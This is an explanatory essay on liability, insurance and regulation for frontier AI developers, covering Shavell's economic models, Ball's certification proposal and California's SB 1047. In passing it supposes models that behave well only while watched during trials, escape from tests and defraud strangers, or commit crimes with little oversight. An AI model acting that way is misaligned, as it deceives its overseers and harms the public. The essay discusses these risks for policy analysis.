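The insurance policies that matter most to AI developers are ordinary business policies. Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay if a faulty product gives wrong information or writes bad code. General liability insurance may pay if a product that contains AI injures someone, and some cyber policies may pay if AI makes a data breach worse. Corporate customers often require developers to carry general liability and cyber insurance.

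In 2025, few of these policies mentioned AI. Trout reports that brokers expected them to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from invented facts and copyright claims. Courts usually read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour. The policies were less likely to cover catastrophes, because standard policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. If that limit is $5 million and one error leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5 million in total.

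Insurers have since started to exclude AI by name. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in late 2025. By July 2026, insurers seemed to be getting ready to use such exclusions more widely, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market in which most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, leaving claims open to dispute. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

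Specialised AI policies exist, but few companies have bought them. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, says that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that many companies have lost cover for AI without realising it (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026). Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, worries that these exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, and proposes four government measures to build up the insurance market (*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, 2026). Allen wants insurance to speed up the use of AI, whereas Weil wants it to hold back models that nobody will insure.

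In its filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, as Sellers reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). Anthropic has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit. Its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, an amount smaller than the $2 billion of catastrophe cover that Trout would require each frontier developer to buy.

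## Economic objections to relying on lawsuits after the fact

Compulsory insurance makes developers pay for risk in advance, but only up to the amount of coverage that insurers will sell. Above that amount, liability makes developers more careful only if they fear a lawsuit that may come years later or never. Since the 1980s, economists have studied when that fear is enough and when governments should set safety rules instead.

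### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell listed four things that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He thought existing law mostly made sense by these tests, since it left everyday accidents to the courts and regulated serious hazards to health and the environment.

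Frontier AI developers know more about their models than any agency does. This favours liability, which leaves decisions about safety to them. Trout adds that developers also know more than the businesses that use the models, which is a reason to make developers liable rather than their customers. Developers' advantage in knowledge is smaller if they don't understand their own models or, as Ramakrishnan fears, avoid looking for dangers.

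Two strong objections to relying on liability are that a catastrophe could cost many times what a developer can pay, and that victims might not sue. Shavell expected suits to be rare where harm is widely spread or hard to trace, as with pollution. Fraud committed with AI may fit that description, and after human extinction no one would be alive to sue. Suits are more likely after a large, obvious disaster that people survive, because there would be thousands of victims seeking compensation.

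The costs of running each system are less decisive. An agency costs money every year, while courts cost little until someone is hurt, but lawsuits are expensive once they start. Shavell cites estimates that they use up a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House on AI, writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that about half of the money from tort cases reaches victims, against 85% in the federal programme for vaccine injuries. Either system would cost little compared with a catastrophe that caused a $1 trillion loss.

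Shavell turned the comparison into mathematics in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company facing liability chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, *q* is the chance that someone sues, *h* is the harm and *y* is what the company owns. It spends too little if *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*. A regulator can't see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard to suit the average. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

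Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer spending *x* million dollars on safety has a 1/*x* chance of a disaster, so spending $100 million leaves a 1% chance. One developer's disaster would cost $10 billion and another's $490 billion. Each developer has $40 billion to lose, and victims always sue.

| Policy | Safer developer spends | Riskier developer spends | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
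| Ideal | $100 million | $700 million | $1.6 billion |
| One standard for both | $500 million | $500 million | $2.0 billion |
| Liability alone | $100 million | $200 million | $2.85 billion |

Regulation does better in this case even though it makes the safer developer waste a lot of money. Liability alone would do equally well if the developers had about $112 billion to lose. Adding liability to the regulatory standard would change nothing unless the riskier developer had more than $250 billion to lose, because with less at stake it would not spend more than the required $500 million.

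Shavell found that using both regulation and liability is usually best. The regulatory standard can then be lower, because liability pushes the riskier companies to exceed it. But if a company's assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, liability adds nothing to regulation. The prospect of liability for a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars would still influence a company as rich as Google, but liability for extinction would not influence any company.

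### An award that depends on a guess

Weil's punitive damages give up one of liability's main advantages over taxation. Shavell points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) that a government has to estimate the expected harm to tax a risk, whereas a court only has to make the injurer pay for harm that happened. A court that charges for a catastrophe that didn't happen has to estimate the expected harm too, and has to do so again in every case.

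There is no record of losses to base the estimate on. Car insurers can count crashes, but nobody has a count of AI catastrophes. Expert judgments of the risk of extinction differ by several orders of magnitude, and the award moves in proportion. At $10 million for each of eight billion lives, Weil's rule gives these figures:

| Estimated chance that the system would cause extinction | Punitive damages |
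|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $800 trillion |

The problem remains if the jury combines the experts' estimates. Suppose one witness puts the risk at one in a million, another puts it at one in a hundred, and the jury finds them equally credible. The ordinary average is about one in 200, which gives an award of $400 trillion. If the jury instead uses the midpoint in orders of magnitude, one in 10,000, the award is $8 trillion. With the ordinary average, the lower estimate hardly affects the result, so for a very large award a plaintiff needs only one alarmed expert whom the jury finds as credible as the other side's.

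The disagreement matters less than the table suggests, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer with $50 billion would lose everything at any risk estimate above about one in 1.6 million, so the jury would only have to decide whether the risk was above or below that threshold. But the developer would then pay the same for a one-in-a-million risk as for a 1% risk.

This is a serious objection to punitive damages for extinction, but it is weaker for disasters that resemble past ones, such as a large cyberattack, and it doesn't apply to compensation for actual harm. Shavell concludes that governments should use liability as fully as they can and tax only to make up for lawsuits nobody would bring. That supports something like Trout's proposal to charge developers in advance for uninsurable risk. The government would still have to guess, but it could make one guess for the whole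 industry and revise it, instead of leaving each jury to make its own.

### Juries and hindsight

A jury considers the risk after something has gone wrong. If a model has just deceived a hundred patients, its developer's confidence in it will look foolish, and any test the developer skipped will seem obviously necessary. Weil's rule requires jurors to estimate the risk as it appeared before release, which is hard to do once they know the outcome.

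Hindsight is also a problem for negligence. Shavell notes that if courts sometimes misjudge how careful a company was, companies may take too much care to avoid being wrongly found negligent. Under strict liability, the jury does not have to judge the company's care, which gives Weil's proposal an advantage over Ramakrishnan's. However, Weil's proposal loses that advantage when the same jury has to set punitive damages.

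Ball doubts that juries are competent to judge technical risks. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), he describes the case of Dewayne Johnson, a California school groundskeeper who was soaked in the weedkiller Roundup when his hose broke and who later developed cancer. A jury awarded him $289 million, which appeals reduced to $21 million. More than 150,000 other lawsuits followed and cost the manufacturer over $10 billion. Ball asks why jurors should overrule the Environmental Protection Agency, which considers Roundup's active ingredient unlikely to cause cancer.

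Ball's example is less one-sided than he suggests. He counts the World Health Organization among the bodies that found cancer unlikely, but its cancer research agency had classified the ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015. The jury was choosing between experts, as juries in drug and medical cases often do. The size of the award supports Ball better, since it fell by more than 90% on appeal. If courts differ that much over the damages for one man's cancer, they will probably differ more over the expected cost of a catastrophe.

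*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) shows that when courts make mistakes, the risk of being sued can also deter companies from entering a market or inventing things. If the activity is worth more to society than to the company, the government may do better to set safety standards in advance and reduce the penalties for companies that meet them, or sometimes protect those companies from lawsuits completely. Many everyday uses of AI probably fit that condition, but a release that earns its developer billions while exposing everyone else to a small chance of disaster may not.

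### Developers who don't expect to pay

Liability can't deter a developer that expects never to pay. If the developer thinks its model is safe, compulsory insurance can partly solve this problem. A developer that expects to transform the world before any court can rule is harder to deter. Anton Leicht raises this possibility in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*. He thinks such cases are a small share of plausible futures but include many of the ways AI could go badly wrong. In Shavell's model, this belief lowers *q*, so a developer that sees only a 20% chance of ever having to pay a $50 billion judgment will treat it as $10 billion.

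Competition may make this worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two identical competitors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both equally, whichever one caused it.

In a simplified version, winning is worth $40 billion, and if one developer waits, the other releases. Either release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost each developer $100 billion. Releasing therefore has an expected gain of $39 billion, and waiting has an expected loss of $1 billion. If the catastrophe would instead cost each developer $10 trillion, the expected loss is $60 billion from releasing and $100 billion from waiting, so the developer is still $40 billion better off releasing. The size of the shared catastrophe doesn't affect the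 choice. Tan calls the range in which competitors go ahead despite expecting a loss the "suicide region".

Private liability does make a difference, because only the developer that caused the catastrophe pays it. In Tan's model, it closes the region when it reaches twice the loss that a catastrophe would impose on each competitor, so that the developer covers both losses. Sharing the prize with the loser also works. In the simplified version, a developer facing a 1% chance of liability would have to owe $4 trillion, more than any developer could pay, before waiting became the better choice. Tan argues that liability would still deter developers in advance, because they can't tell whether a failure would be survivable, but admits that nobody could enforce it after an extinction.

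Tan also predicts that smaller disasters, or warning shots, won't slow the race, because the winner's prize is as large as before. Weil's proposal partly answers this objection by making the responsible developer pay damages for a warning shot. In Tan's model, a cost that falls on one competitor can slow the race, although the damages would have to be very large.

The result depends on the rival going ahead regardless and being just as dangerous. If waiting persuades the rival to wait, the shared catastrophe matters again. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, set before the race begins, in which both sides can hold back if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of moving first. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies choose how fast to advance. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the companies race indefinitely when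 the risk is low but not when it is high, and they find it harder to slow down together if they can hide what their systems can do. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) keeps Tan's model but replaces liability with a voluntary scheme that would use part of the gains from the race to speed up safety research.

The objection applies strongly to a developer that thinks it is close to a decisive lead, but only weakly to one that expects to be selling subscriptions in five years, when the first judgments arrive.

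### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have modelled the choice between liability and testing for AI in successive versions of a paper. They assume that nobody knows how much harm a new algorithm will do to outsiders, and that testing it in limited use can reduce this uncertainty.

The first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concludes that neither regulatory approval nor liability achieves the best outcome alone. It finds that combining liability with mandatory trials does achieve the best outcome if trials are cheap, even when developers can't pay for all the harm. Another version says only that the combination comes close to the best outcome.

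The May 2026 version instead recommends that the regulator decide whether to allow immediate release or require a trial and, after a trial, whether the developer may release the algorithm or must withdraw it. Taxes equal to the expected harm fail in this version because developers and the regulator disagree about the risk and the regulator can't observe what developers believe.

Liability has a similar weakness. Suppose a regulator thinks a model has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm, while its developer thinks the chance is 0.1%. The regulator expects $100 million of harm, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million. Multiplying damages by ten would correct this, but the regulator doesn't know that ten is the right multiplier, and the next developer may need a different one.

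The case for mandatory trials is strong if trials are safe and informative. But a dangerous model could pass by behaving well while people are watching it, and a model that escapes during a trial could do the harm the trial was supposed to prevent. Liability would still be useful for those failures, up to the amount the developer could pay.

### Ball's history of product liability

Ball's case against liability starts with the last time American reformers relied on it. He writes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* that for most of US history, contracts determined who paid when a product hurt its buyer. Negligence was hard to prove, and a victim who had contributed to the accident in any way could lose the case. This worked badly once people were buying cars and packaged drugs from large corporations on terms they couldn't negotiate.

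In the mid-20th century, a group of judges and scholars, including Roger Traynor and Guido Calabresi, set out to make manufacturers pay for injuries their products caused. They expected companies to buy insurance and compete to make safer products. Courts began to apply strict liability to products and to override contracts that disclaimed it. The American Law Institute wrote the new rule into its Restatement in 1964, and most states adopted it within a few years, with very little involvement from legislatures.

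Ball calls the result a failure. Between the late 1970s and early 1980s, the cost of malpractice insurance rose 30% a year. Day-care centres and towns struggled to find affordable cover, and some towns removed diving boards from their pools. Most plaintiffs still lost while a few won enormous sums, so Ball compares the system to a casino. He sees the reformers' hopes repeated in today's arguments that liability and insurance will produce a "race to the top" in AI safety.

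The insurance crisis is good evidence that liability can make useful things scarce. The rest of Ball's account is less well supported. He concedes that the evidence on how many lives strict liability saved is mixed, so his assessment omits its main benefit. He also suggests that the new system plausibly contributed to nearly every unwelcome American trend since 1971, which probably overstates the effect of tort law.

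The law has also changed since then. The Restatement of the late 1990s replaced strict liability for product designs with the test that weighs risks against usefulness, and Ball corrected his essay to say so. In the 2025 paper, he accepts that later reforms, such as caps on damages, made the system more predictable. His history is therefore a warning against strict liability for everything AI does, which Ramakrishnan also opposes, but it is less relevant to ordinary negligence or to strict liability for the few companies that train frontier models.

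### Should developers pay when customers misuse a model?

Ball accepts that AI developers should be liable for many harms. For example, if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and started defrauding strangers, he thinks OpenAI should face lawsuits. But he objects to making developers pay when a customer misuses a model to hurt someone else.

Ball argues that AI is becoming a platform like the telephone network or the electricity grid, and someone defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company. He says intelligence is even more general, so almost any harm is a foreseeable result of its use. He imagines a world of apes where someone finds a spring whose water makes drinkers as intelligent as humans. If the spring's owner were liable for everything customers ever did with their intelligence, he argues, nobody would sell the water.

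The analogy is an objection to making developers pay for all misuse, but under negligence the owner of the spring would owe nothing if selling the water was reasonable. Phone companies can do little about what callers say, whereas developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for suspicious use. Ball himself lists both among the safeguards for which only developers can take primary responsibility. If a developer carelessly leaves them out, there is little reason for an injured bystander to bear the loss instead of the developer.

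Ball has also suggested that AI systems could negotiate contracts dividing the risk between developers and their business customers. He accepts that such contracts would not suit catastrophes, and they cannot bind bystanders who never signed them.

Ball's practical objections are stronger. Plaintiffs sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on a model from Anthropic. If Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, even if the start-up was the careless party. Developers of open models would also face something close to strict liability, he says, because a plaintiff could always point out that a closed model is easier to monitor. Under negligence, a jury could consider the benefits of openness, but a small developer might settle rather than rely on that.

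Ball also worries that randomly chosen jurors would write the first real safety standards for AI, and that one bad ruling could set American companies back months in their competition with China. Legislatures could reduce the uncertainty by setting the liability rule in advance, as Weil wants. A delay of a few months could be harmful or beneficial, depending on how dangerous the next models are. In Tan's model, competitors always deploy too early.

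### Certification in exchange for immunity

Ball proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to set safety and security standards for frontier developers. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit it every year. In return, the developer would have a safe harbour from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for harm from its own use of its models.

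Ball expects competition between the private bodies to keep the rules cheap and up to date, and thinks private money, including philanthropy, could fund the bodies amply. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke that body's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits at once. This penalty may be too severe to use. If one body had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose nearly every leading developer to lawsuits because of one company's failure.

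The exchange also removes the pressure on riskier companies to do more than the standard requires, which Shavell found the most useful part of combining liability with regulation. The private bodies would have to get their standards right without that pressure. In comments LawAI published on California's draft report, Weil and Arnold call safe harbours a risky strategy because nobody yet knows how large the dangers are or how well the precautions work.

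Ball offers a milder version that would help, in which the full protection could end at $500 million of property damage. Above that, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, or the developer could have no protection. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a sympathetic critique, would set the limit far lower, at two to three times the median verdict among those over $10 million, which is $23.8 million. It would also require developers to carry insurance and the private bodies to put up capital that they could lose. With a low limit and compulsory insurance, the plan would look much like Trout's, with private auditors added.

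Leicht points out that developers will join only if they fear the courts, so the plan gives the government a reason to preserve the system that Ball calls a casino. Ball expects corporate customers to trust certified developers more, which might persuade some companies to join anyway. But a developer that expects its next model to transform the economy may care about neither lawsuits nor customers, and so have no incentive to join a voluntary scheme.

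## California's SB 1047

Ball's certification scheme would be voluntary, whereas California's SB 1047 would have been compulsory for frontier developers. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, some months before Ball proposed his scheme, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The bill mainly required developers to take precautions, and let the state's Attorney General take them to court if they didn't. It gave injured people no new right to sue, although it is often described as a liability law. Tech Policy Press, for instance, wrote that it would have established legal liability so that injured people could hold AI companies to account.

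### Which models and which harms

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered retrained versions of these models if the retraining took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put the largest existing models at about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the $100 million threshold.

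Developers had to guard against "critical harms":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it
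- other harms of comparable severity

A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

The $500 million figure defined what developers had to guard against, not when the state could sue. Tech Policy Press misread it when it also wrote that companies would have been liable only for harms on this scale. If a developer had skipped a required test and a hacker had then used its model to do $5 million of damage to a hospital's computers, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty, provided the violation caused the damage.

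### What developers had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests, safeguards and conditions for a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could ask for the full one.

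Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Starting in 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours.

Developers had the same duties before using a model in-house for anything beyond training and testing. The bill therefore covered stolen models and models used only in-house, and product liability would probably cover neither.

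### What the state could win in court

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaching these safety duties. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for later ones.

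The Attorney General could also seek court orders, compensatory damages and punitive damages, with no cap on the damages. Punitive damages would follow the ordinary rule in California's Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

If a rich parent company put its AI work in a subsidiary with few assets to avoid liability, a court could make both companies pay under another clause. The clause would not help if the whole group was judgment-proof. Developers also could not use contracts to shift their liability under the bill to customers.

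### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

In the March version, a developer had to decide before training a model whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the other duties. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that developers who couldn't rule out the danger could still train the model if they put safeguards in place.

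In June, a second committee removed this exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the protocol at that stage had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In August, legislators replaced this "reasonable assurance" requirement with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model. The new duty depends on what the developer does rather than on whether its plan is likely to work. If nobody knows how to make very capable models safe, a developer might take every sensible precaution and still be unable to give reasonable assurance. The change moved the bill towards the negligence standard that Ramakrishnan favours and further from the strict liability that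 Weil wanted.

Legislators also changed what the state could do before anyone was hurt. The March version would have let the state seek a penalty for any violation, but a court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model only after harm or when a threat was imminent. The final text allowed court orders for any violation, but penalties only after harm or when a threat was imminent. A developer with a poor protocol that had endangered nobody could therefore have been fined under the March version, but only ordered to improve the protocol under the final one.

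### Anthropic's letter

The August changes followed a letter from Anthropic to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that best practices did not exist yet and that the state could easily be wrong about what works. Its own safety policy had taken months to draft, and it still found many ambiguities during the first product launch under that policy.

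Anthropic wanted to rely on deterrence instead. Each company would design and publish its own safety plan, and the state would mainly check that the company was honest about it. If shortcomings in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic described the bill as mostly "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law". It accepted that a laptop maker should not be liable for a terrorist's attack, because the maker can't realistically prevent one. But it argued that a developer can train a model to refuse, and so should have a duty to take reasonable measures.

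| Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Included |
| Abolish a proposed Frontier Model Division | Included, though an existing agency and a new board took over some powers |
| Before harm, enforce only against missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly included: limits on penalties but not on court orders |
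| Drop rules on uniform pricing | Included |
| Drop checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power | Not included |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Not included: 72 hours |

In a second letter that August, Anthropic wrote that tying safety protocols to liability would give companies real incentives to plan for foreseeable risks, but it still had concerns about the auditing rules. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) explains that the agency could set binding requirements for auditors, so the bill still allowed some regulation before harm occurred.

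Anthropic made a good case against detailed rules in a field with few established methods. Its case for deterrence is less convincing. In its July letter, Anthropic saw an advantage in letting companies sceptical of catastrophic risk choose not to guard against it, "at their own peril". But most of the harm would fall on other people, and deterrence is weakest for companies that are overconfident or judgment-proof.

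### How a safety protocol could become evidence

To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. They applied to cases the Attorney General brought under the bill. The bill left people's existing rights to sue unchanged, and victims could have used documents such as the protocol in an ordinary negligence suit.

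Suppose a developer promises in its protocol to test every new version of its model for the ability to attack water systems. The developer skips the test for a minor update, and a criminal uses that update to damage a water company's pumps. The water company could use the protocol to show that the developer had foreseen this kind of attack and considered the test a sensible precaution. If rival developers had published protocols with similar tests, the water company could argue that the test was standard practice. It would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the attack, but detailed records of earlier tests could help.

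A developer could also use a good protocol in its defence. However, the bill offered no safe harbour, so a developer that followed its protocol perfectly could still lose if the protocol was inadequate.

This part of the bill would have made it easier to find out what a developer had done. It would also have partly addressed Ramakrishnan's concern that developers will avoid looking for dangers, because testing and record-keeping would have been compulsory. However, a developer could have made its commitments easier to keep by promising fewer tests. Comparison with rivals would have discouraged this only if some of them had promised more.

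In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that legislation could clarify which precautions reasonable care requires of frontier developers. The list of considerations partly did this. But their article does not mention SB 1047, and Anthropic did not cite them in its July letter asking for protocol quality to count.

### How much of Weil's proposal was in the bill

| Weil's proposal | Final text of SB 1047 |
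|---|---|
| Strict liability for harm from advanced AI | No: a duty to take reasonable care |
| Punitive damages for near misses, based on the risk of catastrophe | No: ordinary punitive damages, plus a capped penalty that could apply to imminent threats |
| Compulsory insurance that grows with dangerous capabilities | No: yearly audits but no insurance |

Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, praised the bill as an important first step. His main criticism was that developers would be liable only if they failed to take the required precautions, which might not be enough to keep the public safe.

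The bill already had a punitive damages clause when Weil wrote about it. He says the Senate Judiciary Committee added the clause, and he thought it greatly strengthened the incentive to comply. But he wanted the bill to base the amount of punitive damages on uninsurable risk. The final text did not do this, and it required malice, oppression or fraud, which is the kind of rule Weil wants to abolish.

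The civil penalty came closer to Weil's idea of charging for near misses, because the state could seek it for an imminent threat that had hurt nobody. But the penalty could be far smaller than the expected harm. In Weil's clinical-trial example, the developer had created an expected harm of $2 billion. If its model had taken $200 million of computing power, the penalty for a first violation would be at most $20 million, or 1% of the expected harm. Weil objected that training costs may have little to do with the danger, and asked for penalties based on risk instead. Legislators kept the link to cost but narrowed it from all development costs except labour, in the March version, to computing power alone in the final version.

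### Who was behind the bill

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of legal research on AI catastrophe, had given millions of dollars to the Action Fund's sister charity, the Center for AI Safety. These grants connect the bill to the funder, but not to the research itself.

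The April list of supporters consists mostly of AI safety organisations and small technology companies. It does not include LawAI, but it does include the Future of Life Institute, which gave LawAI a small grant in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in support of the bill and cited no tort scholar.

Weil's article, which LawAI republished on its website, is the clearest case of one of the liability scholars trying to influence the bill. But the legislature did not adopt strict liability, risk-based punitive damages or compulsory insurance. Weil has mentioned talking to state legislators, so he may have had some influence in private. Anthropic's influence is much easier to document, since several of its requests appeared in the bill's text within weeks. The idea that liability should deter developers therefore seems to have reached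 the bill mainly through Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated.

### Open models, start-ups and vague standards

Opponents included the Chamber of Commerce, several technology trade associations and the Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns to limit lawsuits. CalChamber (2024) argued that the bill's requirements were confusing and infeasible, and that AI safety was a federal matter.

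Open models raised the hardest problem because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it, and the developer can neither monitor its use nor take it back. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for preventing critical harm from a retrained copy until someone else had done enough retraining to count as the developer of a new model.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill, doubted that developers could do this. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while OpenAI said that further training on about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as many, could begin to change a model's behaviour. But retraining counted as creating a new model only if it used almost a third of the computing power needed to train a covered model. The original developer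 would therefore be responsible for a great deal of retraining done by others.

The August amendments may have made this less clear by adding the $10 million cost threshold to the definition of a retrained copy as well as to that of a new model. Under a literal reading, a copy retrained for $5,000 was neither a retrained copy nor a new model. The original model could still have "materially enabled" the harm, so its developer would probably not have escaped responsibility.

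Supporters could answer some of the other fears about open models. The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so they would not have had to build a kill switch into the models users downloaded. Weil conceded that the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development, but thought this was justified when a developer couldn't confidently rule out that its model could do enormous damage. In 2025, Ball judged that the benefits of open frontier models probably still outweighed the added risks, though he said this could change. Weil and Ball disagree mainly about how dangerous the models are, which courts would have decided model by model under the bill's duty of reasonable care.

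The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies. Wiener replied that the vast majority of start-ups would have no new duties, because few could spend $100 million on training a model. His reply answers the complaint about direct costs, but a start-up that builds its product on a larger company's free model would still suffer if that company stopped publishing its models.

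Opponents also complained that developers could not know which "industry best practices" they had to follow. The Senate Judiciary Committee partly agreed, calling the language arguably too vague and noting how often the word "reasonable" appeared. The final text required developers only to consider best practices and official guidance, not to follow all of them. It also used a standard that judges already knew, but no court had applied that standard to a frontier model, so the first developers sued would still have had little precedent to guide them.

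### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate passed it 30–9 the next day, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large models. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

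The industry coalition had made the same point about small models in April. It is a fair criticism of the threshold. Ball notes that many such thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. But it is a weak argument for leaving the largest models unregulated too, especially since the sponsors could have addressed it by covering more models.

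Newsom's veto is poor evidence that California rejected liability for AI developers. He did not mention liability, punitive damages or lawsuits. He rejected the argument that states should leave AI safety to the federal government, agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences.

Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in overseeing massive corporations, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Newsom also announced that a group of experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails". When the group published a draft report in 2025, Weil and Arnold objected that it treated insurance as a way to make companies bear their own costs even without liability. They argued that insurance probably wouldn't work unless companies were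 also liable for the harm. Anthropic later endorsed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, and said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 in doing so (Anthropic, 2025).

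## State bills after the SB 1047 veto

Since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, some state legislators have tried to widen AI developers' liability and others to narrow it. The resulting laws mostly require disclosure and change private lawsuits very little. None of the measures in the table would require developers to carry insurance.

| Measure | Liability standard | Who may sue | Insurance duty | Safe harbour | Status |
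|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island S 358 and H 5224 (2025) | Strict, if the model did something that would be wrongful in a person | Injured people who were not using the model | None | None | S 358 held for further study, March 2025 |
| New York A 8833 (2025) | The same | The same | None | None | In committee, January 2026 |
| Rhode Island H 8052 (2026) | The same, but for AI of any size | Anyone injured | None | Complete defence if the model met the human standard of care | In committee, March 2026 |
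| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Intent or recklessness, for the largest harms | Injured people who can prove it | None | Yes, for developers that publish a safety protocol and a report | Back in the Assignments Committee, May 2026 |
| California SB 813 (2026) | Unchanged | Unchanged | None | None in the final text | Signed September 2026 |
| California AB 316 (2025) | Unchanged, but defendants can't blame the AI's autonomy | Unchanged | None | None | In force since January 2026 |
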